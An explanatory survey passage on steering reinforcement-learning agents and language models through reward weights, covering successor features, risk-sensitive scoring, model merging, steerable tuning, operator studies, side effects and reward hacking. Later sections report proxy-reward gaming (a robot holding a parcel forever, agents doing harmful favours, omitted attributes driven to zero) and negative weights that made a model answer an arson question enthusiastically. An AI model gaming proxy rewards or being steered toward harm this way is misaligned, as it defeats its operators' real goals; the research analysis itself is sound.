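On samples of 100,000 moves, this penalty raised the average score over all tasks and data sources from 99 to 148. A related penalty, on predicted visits to states instead of values, raised it to 136. But the source of the data mattered more than the penalty. With complete recordings, the agent without a penalty averaged 389 on data from a program that sought out novelty and 111 on data from random actions. The value penalty brought these scores to 390 and 131. On a benchmark with narrower recordings, from controllers trained to do a single task, the agent without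 a penalty reached only 10% of the score of a standard algorithm trained for that task. The penalty raised the agent's score almost sevenfold, but it was still lower than the standard algorithm's.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that many of the total visits to a state predicted by such agents were negative, which is impossible, and others were enormous. The penalty on predicted visits brought the totals closer to plausible values, but large errors remained. Their method, BREEZE, estimates future values only from actions in the recordings. It uses a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones, and the agent picks the proposal with the highest value. It also replaces the original networks with larger, attention-based ones.

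The table gives their scores on recordings from the novelty-seeking program:

| Body and amount of data | Forward-backward | With value penalty | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, all data | 661 | 653 | 693 |
| Walker, 100,000 moves | 264 | 350 | 525 |
| Four-legged, all data | 671 | 609 | 725 |
| Four-legged, 100,000 moves | 176 | 233 | 474 |
| Robot arm, all data | 32 | 46 | 84 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 moves | 7 | 9 | 36 |

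Across four sources of data, BREEZE beat the original method in all 12 comparisons on full data and in 11 of 12 on small samples, but it needs more computation to choose each action. When data are plentiful, Jeen found that the value penalty brought a slight gain on average, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' tests the penalised agent scored below the original in 10 of 12 cases, often by less than the variation between runs.

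Both studies report scores from the point in training when the agents performed best, which the experimenters found by repeatedly testing them on the tasks. An operator who faces a new task after deployment can't do this, and should expect somewhat lower scores.

### Average reward and rare accidents

Even if every condition holds and the values are exact, the agent may do something its operator would never accept, because an action value is an average. For example, a robot might have a choice between a safe route that is always worth 4 and a fast route that is worth 8 nineteen times in twenty but otherwise ends in a crash worth −20. The fast route averages 6.6, so the robot takes it.

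Raising the penalty for a crash is one answer, but the operator would have to know how likely a crash is to set the right penalty. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, instead change how the agent scores uncertain totals. If R is the total reward in a run, the score is

U(R) = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

A negative β makes the agent cautious, and as β approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary average. With β = −0.1, the fast route scores 2.3, so the robot takes the safe route.

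To calculate this for new weights, the agent would need the whole distribution of each feature's total. Gimelfarb and colleagues therefore also use an approximation:

U(R) ≈ ψ·w + (β/2) wᵀΣw

Σ is a table of how much each feature total varies and how the totals vary together. The agent learns it along with ψ for every stored policy, and can then score the policy under any weights immediately. The approximation is least accurate for rare disasters, because they can produce the same variance as frequent small losses. It gives the fast route 4.7 instead of 2.3, so the robot would take that route and risk a crash. The operator would need a β of about −0.14 or lower to keep the robot on the safe route.

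The size of the weights also starts to matter. Doubling them all doubles the average but multiplies the penalty for variation by four, so the robot becomes more cautious. An operator used to thinking of weights as ratios could easily miss this.

Training cautious policies isn't enough if they are then combined using ordinary averages. In one of Gimelfarb and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a grid with two kinds of trap and may slip. One stored policy was trained with a penalty of 20 for each kind and takes a wide detour. The other was trained with no penalty for either and goes straight across. The new task has a penalty of 20 for only one kind. With ordinary averages, GPI failed to find the best cautious route, even though each stored policy was the best cautious one for its own task. When the agent scored the policies with β = −0.1 instead, it found that route by combining parts of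 both.

Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that the guarantees of GPI then hold for the cautious score. They report better trade-offs between reward and risk than with ordinary successor features, in navigation and with a simulated arm. The guarantees still apply to a single score for each policy, so enough reward can outweigh some danger at any fixed β.

A designer can also limit accidents separately from the reward. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, state such limits as constraints and have the agent reuse its stored policies to collect as much reward as it can within them. The usual technique is to penalise each unit of the limited quantity and raise the penalty until the limit holds. If a reward feature measures that quantity, the penalty is one more weight. Feng and colleagues' method works only with a finite list of actions,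 and they note that it depends on having useful successor features. Constraints here also normally apply to averages, so a robot allowed 0.05 collisions per run can collide in one run out of twenty and still meet the limit. If a robot must never collide, it needs a hard stop outside the learned system.

### Checks before using new weights

These checks take the conditions in turn. None of them can detect harm to something that no feature measures.

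1. **The reward.** Calculate the weighted reward for a varied set of moves the regression did not use, and compare it with the reward you want. Look at the largest errors, and at whether the same outcomes come out on top.
2. **The distance.** Rescale the vectors and find the nearest trained weights. Be especially wary if a weight has a sign that it never had in training.
3. **Impossible values.** With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, a value above 10 is an error, as is a negative total for a feature that only counts things. Where the range from the training tasks is narrow, check that the network's estimates lie inside it.
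4. **The data.** Run the new behaviour in simulation and count how often it takes actions that are rare or missing in the recordings for similar states.
5. **The world.** Repeat the runs with a heavier load, a more slippery floor and noisier sensors. If performance collapses just outside the training range, find out whether the real conditions stay within it.
6. **The worst runs.** Record every run separately and look at the bad ones as well as the average. After n independent runs without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n, so it takes some 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.
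7. **The alternative.** Run the nearest stored policy on the same tests. If the combined behaviour isn't clearly better, use the stored policy, whose habits are already known.

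## Language models steered by reward weights

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Once the model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it by reinforcement learning. A reward model, typically a second network trained on human judgements, scores each finished answer, and the tuning makes high-scoring answers more likely. These scores serve as the reward features. If one score measures helpfulness and another measures harmlessness, an operator can state a goal as two weights, as the robot's owner did for coffee and food. *One Model for All* (2026) calls a model *controllable* if its answers follow such requests, and contrasts this with alignment to one fixed preference.

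### Multiplying tuned models

During tuning, developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, partly because reward models are imperfect and answers get worse if the tuning pushes their scores too high. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of an answer y and π(y) its probability after tuning, the tuning maximises

E[r(y)] − β E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Both averages are over the tuned model's answers, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model is

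π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and put the result into the first expression, which becomes

β log Z − β E[log(π(y)/π\*(y))]

The remaining average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are the same.

Now suppose that developers tune two models from the same start with the same β, one for each reward. If the weights add up to 1, then

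π₀ exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β) = [π₀ exp(r₁/β)]^w₁ × [π₀ exp(r₂/β)]^w₂

Each bracket is one of the tuned models times a constant. The best model for the weighted reward is therefore π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a question has three possible answers: a detailed one, a refusal, and a detailed one with safety advice. The starting model gives each a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. With equal weights, the weighted rewards are 1, 1 and 1.25.

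| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| With advice | 1 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The product correctly makes the answer with advice the most likely, whereas averaging the probabilities makes it the least likely. Averaging is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which model answers.

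Like item 3 behind the left door, the answer with advice is best for neither reward alone. The product finds it only because of the penalty. As β approaches zero, the first model always gives the detailed answer and the second always refuses, so neither contains any information about the third answer. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that without a suitable penalty, no method that uses only the tuned models is guaranteed to come close to the best result.

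The size of the weights also matters for a language model, although doubling every weight made no difference to the coffee robot's best behaviour. Weights of (1, 1) have the same effect as weights of (0.5, 0.5) with β halved, and they raise the probability of the answer with advice from 0.39 to 0.45. With these weights, the product has to be divided by π₀ once, because the weights add up to 2. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this effect to adjust the strength of tuning at run time, by mixing the predictions of the starting model and a single tuned model.

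### One token at a time

Shi and colleagues multiply the models' probabilities for the next token, pick the token with the highest product, and repeat. They work token by token because there are far too many possible answers to multiply the models' probabilities for each whole answer and rescale the products. They acknowledge that this shortcut can make the results worse.

Suppose that, in the three-answer example, the detailed answer and the refusal begin with the same word. Model 1 gives this word a probability of 0.76, mostly because it would go on to the detailed answer, and model 2 gives it 0.65, mostly because it would go on to refuse. The rescaled product for the word is 0.71. After this word, the detailed answer and the refusal are equally likely, so sampling one token at a time gives each a probability of about 0.35. The answer with advice, which should have been the most likely,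 becomes the least likely at about 0.29.

The robot made the same mistake at the left door when it added value functions, because each one was based on a different later choice. The formula is exact for whole answers because a whole answer is a single choice with nothing after it. When the model generates an answer token by token, it faces the same problem as in entropy-regularised control, where the sum needs a correction for disagreement about later choices.

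In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared multiplying probabilities token by token with multiplying the probabilities of whole answers. They used GPT-2, a small and old model, to combine predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", then generated 200 completions and scored each one both ways. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy", which starts with a word that suits both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". The whole-answer product had a correlation of 0.958 with the model's probabilities for a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, while the token-by-token product had a correlation of only 0.090. The gap between the two methods is probably smaller for two models lightly tuned from the same starting model, since their predictions differ less. Chan and colleagues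 reduce the gap by extending many partial answers in parallel and reweighting them as they grow. The result approaches the exact whole-answer product as the number of partial answers increases.

### Rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding

An older method averages the models' parameters (the numbers inside the network, also called weights) instead of combining their predictions. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) named it *Rewarded soups*. With reward weights of (0.7, 0.3), each parameter of the combined model is 0.7 times its value in the first model plus 0.3 times its value in the second. The result is one ordinary model, so running it takes no extra computation.

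Rame and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7b to summarise text, once for completeness and once for factual accuracy. They compared averages of these two models with models trained separately for a range of reward weights, and measured how far each set of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles the averaged models scored 0.367 and the separately trained models 0.340, while on Reddit posts the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging therefore did almost as well as separate training and needed only two training runs.

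Averaging parameters works for language models even though it takes no account of what the models are for, which was Barreto and colleagues' objection to it in robots. Rame and colleagues attribute this success to the shared starting model, which keeps the parameters close together. The method fails for networks trained from scratch, and Shi and colleagues prove that even a shared starting model does not guarantee success. In one of their examples, reversing the signs of two sets of parameters in an attention layer leaves a model's output unchanged because the signs cancel, but averaging the altered model with another can ruin the result.

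Shi and colleagues call their own token-by-token method *multi-objective decoding*. They tuned Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on the three, their method earned 12.8% more reward than a soup. It did worse than separate training when balancing harmlessness against humour. It also has to run every tuned model for each token.

Another experiment combined three models with different skills, one of them tuned for coding. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights, it scored 22.0, lower than even the weakest of the three models, which scored 26.2. An operator therefore can't assume that a mixture will perform somewhere between the models it combines.

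Negative weights also work, which is a risk. When Shi and colleagues changed the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model responded enthusiastically to a question about arson. This happened without anyone training a harmful model, because a model tuned to be harmless contains information about which answers are harmful, and a negative weight makes those answers more likely. The soup with the same weights only repeated one word.

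Related methods leave a single model unchanged and use a reward model for each preference to guide the choice of every token. *MATO* (2026) notes that these token-level reward models take substantial resources to obtain as preferences change.

### Models that take the weights as an input

One network can handle every weighting of the rewards if it receives the weights as an input, as universal successor features do. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several early versions of this approach, including one that writes target rewards into the prompt and one that feeds the weights into the network's attention layers. The paper adapts the approach to let an operator set how cautious the model is about risk.

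Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, begin each prompt with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and train the model on the matching weighted reward. The choice of training weights strongly affected their results. Training mostly on balanced weights was the best of three fixed schemes for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights for which the model currently earns the least reward. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed schemes on both pairs, although a similar rule stalled early in Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva's tests.

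Training MAESTRO on Llama 2 7B took 9 GPU hours, compared with 19 for rewarded soups and 102 for eleven separately trained models. MAESTRO gave the best trade-offs on most tasks and did about as well as a refined version of rewarded soups on humour and helpfulness.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, return to mixing parameters, but train the parts together. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the starting model fixed and adds a small set of extra parameters for each reward. A weight vector that keeps changing during training determines both how the sets are mixed and how much each reward counts. Both the mix and the reward weighting need to vary, because when only one did, the finished model hardly responded to the weights.

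On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's average helpfulness score varied by 1.93 across eleven settings of the weights, compared with 0.30 for a model that read its weights from the prompt. LambdaMix offered better trade-offs than the other methods on all three Qwen models, both between helpfulness and harmlessness and between solving maths problems and following instructions. On a fourth model, Olmo 3 7B, a method that switches between separately trained parts did better. Training LambdaMix required 32,000 generated answers, compared with 64,000 for merging two models and 160,000 for training five separate ones.

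Putting the weights in the prompt worked well for Lee and colleagues but poorly for Karouzos and Aletras. Neither group tested the other's method, and their models and training procedures differed, so these results don't show where it is best to supply the weights.

Individual answers can also depart from the average trend. On Qwen3.5-9B, raising the weight on harmlessness never lowered the average harmlessness score. But for one question about manipulative marketing, the score was 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness, 5.8 with equal weights, and 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs and restricting them where necessary.

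The weights an operator enters may also not reflect how much each reward counts, because LambdaMix divides each score by its spread among several answers to the same question. If helpfulness scores have a spread of 2 and harmlessness scores a spread of 0.5, equal weights make one point of harmlessness count four times as much as one point of helpfulness. This ratio changes from question to question. The rescaling improved the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models, but worsened trade-offs on a task of rewriting comments to hide personal details.

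### Agents that use tools

Many language models now work as agents that search the web, run code or operate a computer. Developers have used the soup idea to combine such agents' skills. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training separate agents for browsing, general computer use and games, then merging their parameters into one agent that kept the specialists' performance.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, found that a plain merge can weaken agents trained with reinforcement learning. They merged three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained for coding, one for tool use and one for long documents. Training had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's parameters, and about half of the parameters in each of the other two. If only one agent has changed a parameter, averaging over all three cuts the change to a third. Yuan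 and colleagues therefore averaged only the changes that agents shared, and kept the others at full size or slightly enlarged them. This raised the mean score over twelve tests from 58.3 to 66.6, compared with 57.8 for the best single specialist. The merge produces one fixed agent, and they did not test whether an operator could shift its priorities.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the product formula to one model with a separate learned prefix for each reward. Its method, PRISM, multiplies the predictions under these prefixes, using weights that an operator can change at run time, and divides by the predictions under another prefix, trained to produce answers that fail on any reward. PRISM beat the other reinforcement-learning methods the paper tried on a test of calling tools correctly. On science questions, it led the next best method by 17.8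 points for one small model but by only 0.6 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. In Karouzos and Aletras's comparison, which did not include tool use, LambdaMix offered better trade-offs than a version of PRISM.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) also balances correct answers against sparing tool use, but it adjusts the weights during training, and the operator cannot set them afterwards.

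*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the operator two settings, chosen with a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt. Each tag corresponds to a penalty per tool call used in training, and the penalty is larger for "low". The table gives the success rate and the average number of tool calls per question on GAIA, a set of long research tasks.

| Qwen3.5 model | Before training | "Low" | "High" |
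|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

The tag always changed the number of calls in the intended direction, but the higher setting improved the success rate only on the 9B model. On the largest model, it led to more calls but fewer correct answers. On four sets of shorter questions, the 9B model did worse under both settings than it had before training.

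### Prompts and edits to activations

A user can give an ordinary language model the same kind of command as MAESTRO, such as "Be 80% harmless", but no training has tied the number to a reward. When Lee and colleagues gave their prompts to the untuned model, its scores covered only a fifth to a quarter of the range. Ye and colleagues' "low" tag removed 1.25 tool calls per question from the untrained 9B model and lowered success by 3.2 points. After training, the tag removed 4.84 calls and lowered success by 0.4 points. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise found that prompts control tool use only coarsely and unreliably. For one model, accuracy fell 2.5 times as much per call removed on hard tasks as on easy ones.

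Another technique changes the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers pass on while it processes a text. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, recorded a model's activations on questions where it was likely to call a tool and on questions where it was not. They calculated the difference between the average activations for the two groups, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was working. On Qwen3-4B, this moved the share of questions with a tool call from almost none to over 90%. Accuracy on obscure facts rose from 29% without searching to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question.

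This method needs no training and no reward, but the operator has to find a suitable multiple by trial. The multiple is not a reward weight, so setting it to 2 does not fix how many searches a correct answer is worth. At a setting of 3, the model began to produce malformed tool calls.

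## Reward weights as instructions from a human operator

If an operator wants a robot to keep farther away from people, retraining it would take time, and the retrained robot might stay too far away. With an adjustable weight on distance from people, the operator can instead raise the weight, watch the robot for a minute, and lower the weight if the robot stays too far away. Software can also log every weight vector, so anyone investigating an accident can see what the operator had asked for.

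These advantages have limits. Going back to the old weights restores the old goal, but it doesn't undo any damage the robot did in the meantime. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, as when a balanced outcome replaced an extreme one near a weight of 0.4. A log is useful only if someone can read it, and a log of commands to BFM-Zero, the humanoid controller from Li and colleagues, would be hard to read because each command is 256 unnamed numbers.

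### People choosing the weights

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 116 people play a cooking game with an AI partner, a single network that takes reward weights as input. Before some rounds, players could set the weight for each of two tasks, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes, to "encourage" (1), "neutral" (0) or "discourage" (−1). In other rounds, they could see the partner's settings but not change them, or could not see them at all. At equal scores, players rated the partner they controlled as more effective and more enjoyable than the one with fixed, visible settings, but no more predictable. When they could choose a partner for a final round, they usually chose the one they could control.

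Players earned a bonus for every dish. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although different settings would have earned as much or more on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. Alternatively, three rounds with the controls may have been too few for players to learn which settings worked best.

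The label "discourage" was also unclear. The partner always earned 1 for each dish served, whoever served it, and "discourage" subtracted 1 when the partner served the dish itself, leaving a net reward of zero. A player who reads "discourage" as "avoid" can't know this without seeing the fixed part of the reward.

Setting weights gets harder when there are more of them. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. The participants watched pairs of video clips, knew which clip an expert preferred, and saw the total reward their current weights gave each clip. The researchers then trained new agents on each participant's final weights.

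Five of the participants had only this information, and their agents landed on the pad in 20% of runs on average. The reported spread implies that one of the five succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. The other six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. If there are no ties, this score is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs, so 12 correct pairs out of 15 give 0.6. These six participants' agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs on average.

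Even with the score, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. They couldn't see how an agent would behave under their weights, because that would have required training one after every adjustment. An operator of a steerable agent can see this within seconds. This is a strong practical argument for steering, provided that the agent is in a simulator or another setting where a bad guess does no harm.

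### From words to weights

Many people would rather say what they want than enter numbers. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that users can instruct by talking to it. The robot has four adjustable weights, for short routes, speed, distance from obstacles and distance from people. One model describes the camera images, a language model turns the user's request into a written rule, and a third model turns the rules that apply into weights between 0 and 1. Users can read and edit the rules, but they can't switch off the basic goals of reaching the destination and avoiding collisions.

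The accuracy of the translation depends heavily on the language model. Sethuraman and colleagues wrote down the correct weights for 27 scenes and compared them with the output of four models, all now old. The best, Mistral Large 2.1, had an average error of 0.10, and the worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 0.44. For distance from people, their errors were 0.04 and 0.81. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.81 nearly reverses the request.

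They then ran the robot five times under each condition in three places:

| Place | Request | Distance from people | Speed | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | None | 1.01 m | 0.23 m/s | 2.82 m |
| Office | Keep away from people | 1.25 m | 0.17 m/s | 2.66 m |
| Home | None | 1.42 m | 0.24 m/s | 3.26 m |
| Home | Keep away from people | 2.01 m | 0.09 m/s | 3.88 m |
| Home | Take a short route | 1.94 m | 0.09 m/s | 2.96 m |
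| Supermarket | None | 0.94 m | 0.20 m/s | 2.31 m |
| Supermarket | Keep away from people | 1.23 m | 0.12 m/s | 3.28 m |

The robot did what the user asked every time, but it also slowed down. In the home, the request for a short route shortened the path by 30 centimetres, but at its lower speed the robot took about 33 seconds instead of 14. It may have slowed down because the language model sets all four weights at once, so a request about one can change the others. The three models together also take about 19 seconds to process a new request, and the robot keeps moving under the old weights until they finish. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the weights may change unexpectedly if a model falsely detects a person or misses one who is there.

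*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) turns language instructions into behaviour without named reward weights. A video model first generates a clip of the agent's body carrying out the instruction. For each frame, an image-matching model then finds the most similar moment in the agent's recorded experience. The agent averages its learned features over those moments and uses the average as its command, as Tirinzoni and colleagues did with recordings of human movement.

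Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 instructions, such as "cartwheel" and "walk like a human", on four simulated bodies, with five runs each. GPT-4o compared each result with that of a baseline agent trained on rewards from an image-and-language model, and chose RLZero in 83.2% of cases. The best rival method won 76.8% of its comparisons with the same baseline, but it needed three to five hours of training per instruction, while RLZero needed about 25 seconds. The baseline was fairly weak, so beating it doesn't show that a person would have been satisfied with the result.

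Before the agent moves, the clip shows the operator how the system has interpreted the words. When Sikchi and colleagues skipped the clip and translated words directly into commands, the win rate on a two-legged walker fell from 91.4% to 65.7%. An operator should also look at the matched moments, since the image-matching model sometimes responded to the background or confused the walker's head with its legs. But a clip of a body crossing a room doesn't specify what the agent should leave undisturbed on the way.

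### What the features leave out

Anything without a feature has a weight of zero, so the agent is indifferent to it. Suppose a robot can reach its food in four moves by knocking over a vase, or in six by going round it. With γ = 0.9, the direct path is worth 0.73 and the detour 0.59, so the robot knocks over the vase. If the vase stood on the longer path instead, the robot would leave it intact, because it neither seeks nor avoids the damage and takes whichever path is shorter.

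Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Jacobian Steer* that BFM-Zero's features describe only the robot's own body, so a reward command cannot refer to a door, a cube or the force of a contact. They got the robot to lift a shutter and walk under it, and to open a door while carrying a cube, by searching in a simulator for sequences of commands that had the right physical effects. This moves the goal from the robot's command to the search program, where its definition can be just as incomplete. A rival method that corrected the joints directly got the robot past the shutter by making it crawl on its torso. Swaminathan and colleagues had to watch the results of their own searches and tighten the definition of success whenever an unintended behaviour met it.

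Indifference does more damage when resources are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants more of each of L attributes in a world that can't provide more of everything at once. The agent's goal includes only some of these attributes, and the agent pursues that goal as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the goal ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could give up a little more of it to gain more of an attribute in the goal.

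Their main theorem adds the condition that, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which can happen through diminishing returns. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level. This holds for every goal that increases with the chosen attributes, so better weights on those attributes would not help.

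One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its owner cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. The system has weights only for revenue and quality. As it raises both, utility climbs to 20, when all four quantities are at 5. The system keeps raising revenue and quality until they reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero (taken here as their minimum), which brings utility down to 14.1. The system's own score, revenue plus quality, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so an owner who watches only that score gets no warning.

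The theorem describes an agent that optimises one fixed goal indefinitely. A robot that fetches a single coffee and then stops has far less opportunity to use up everything else. The result is more worrying for a system that runs for months on the same weights.

### Penalties and small steps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent could keep all the omitted attributes at their present levels, any gain under a suitable incomplete goal would be a real gain for the person. But nobody has a full list of those attributes. A general penalty for side effects is meant to work without such a list. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) splits the design of this penalty into two choices: a baseline state and a measure of how far the present state departs from it.

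The measure it proposes compares which states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached from the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, so the penalty applies even if nobody thought of vases. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. After the agent breaks one vase, it can't, so breaking a second adds nothing to the penalty.

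A designer of a steerable agent could add the penalty as one more feature with a fixed weight, but its influence would still depend on the size of the operator's weights. If the operator multiplies them all by ten, perhaps thinking that only their ratios matter, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the other features.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that could do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. The penalty made cooperation safer, but partly by making the agents cooperate less. Telling agents about the errors their edits had caused worked better. With this feedback, the rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 25.5%, while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5%. When the feedback identified the code responsible, the harmful rate fell to 20.7% and the overall rate rose to 87%.

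In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy, the operator changes the goal regularly. In the website example, revenue and quality are the easiest to improve at first, because raising a quantity from 1 uses much less of the limit than raising it from 7. The owner is therefore right to give weight to these two at the start, and should stop or change the weights when all four quantities reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such steps keep improving the outcome if three conditions hold. The goal must always cover the attributes most worth raising at that moment, the agent must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly compared with the time between commands. If the agent might waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest plan is to switch it off immediately.

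This is a good argument for adjustable weights over fixed ones. But the owner has to notice that diversity and well-being are falling, and no feature measures them.

### When one reward can stand in for another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when an agent can safely optimise a simpler reward in place of the true one. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if the rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, raising the simpler reward can never lower the true one.

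Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If each room is either cleaned or not, the owner can safely leave out the kitchen and set the weights to (1, 1, 0), because the kitchen is never worth more than the attic or the bedroom. Weights of (1, 0, 0) are not safe, because they rank cleaning only the attic, worth 1 to the owner, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

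Even the weights (1, 1, 0) are unsafe if the robot can act at random. Under these weights, a robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5, and one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0. The owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1, so the weights reverse the owner's ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, two rewards avoid every such reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same result holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and for the set of nearly deterministic ones.

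If a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, includes at least two that behave differently, there is always a safe stand-in reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

If the features can vary independently, two weight vectors rank all policies identically only when one is a positive multiple of the other. An operator who wants (0.5, 0.5) and enters (0.51, 0.49) has created a hackable pair, though the loss would normally be tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts every reversal in ranking, however small, and they stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee but doesn't establish how much an operator could lose. In earlier experiments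 that they cite, hand-made proxy rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

A designer can make the set of behaviours finite by offering a short list of commands, each linked to one tested behaviour. Eight commands give only 28 pairs of behaviours to compare, so an operator could watch the behaviours and check that the weights rank them correctly, but the operator loses most of the fine control that weights were supposed to provide.

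### Weights that mislead

Two features that always occur together in training can later occur separately. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot two sensors that both recognised dirt, grass and the target correctly. The test also included lava, which the first sensor registered as grass and the second as the target. The way the designer divided the weight for "target" between the sensors made no difference on the training map, but it could determine whether the robot went into the lava in the test.

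Their solution is to treat the stated weights as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot estimates how likely it is that the true weights are w:

P(w | stated weights) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the list of feature totals that the stated weights produce on the training map, β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at choosing weights, and Z(w) corrects for weights that give every behaviour a high score. The robot then picks the route with the highest worst-case score across the likely weights. If the likely weights on the two sensors range from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a lava cell that registers as the target on only the second sensor scores 0 in the worst case, while the real target, which registers on both, scores 1.

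The same reasoning applies when a designer forgets a feature. The training map had no lava, so a designer who gave lava a weight of zero may never have thought about it. In the tests, the robot that reasoned this way entered lava less often than one that took the weights literally, even when it had only raw measurements and no lava feature. It did less well when a classifier had first labelled the cells as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

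Such a robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer. Their method also needs a lot of planning. Successor features would let the agent score stored policies under many possible weights with little computation. But when an operator changes the weights at run time, the agent has no training map to refer to and would have to guess which situations the operator had in mind.

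Operators can also misjudge a weight's effect from its size. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means to an end can cause severe failures. For example, a robot might earn 100 for delivering a parcel and then wait 10,000 moves for the next one, an average of about 0.01 per move. Its designer adds 0.05 for every move on which it holds a parcel, since it has to hold one to deliver it. The robot can now earn 0.05 per move by holding a parcel forever. If it maximises its average reward, it will never deliver anything, even though the weight on delivery is 2,000 times larger.

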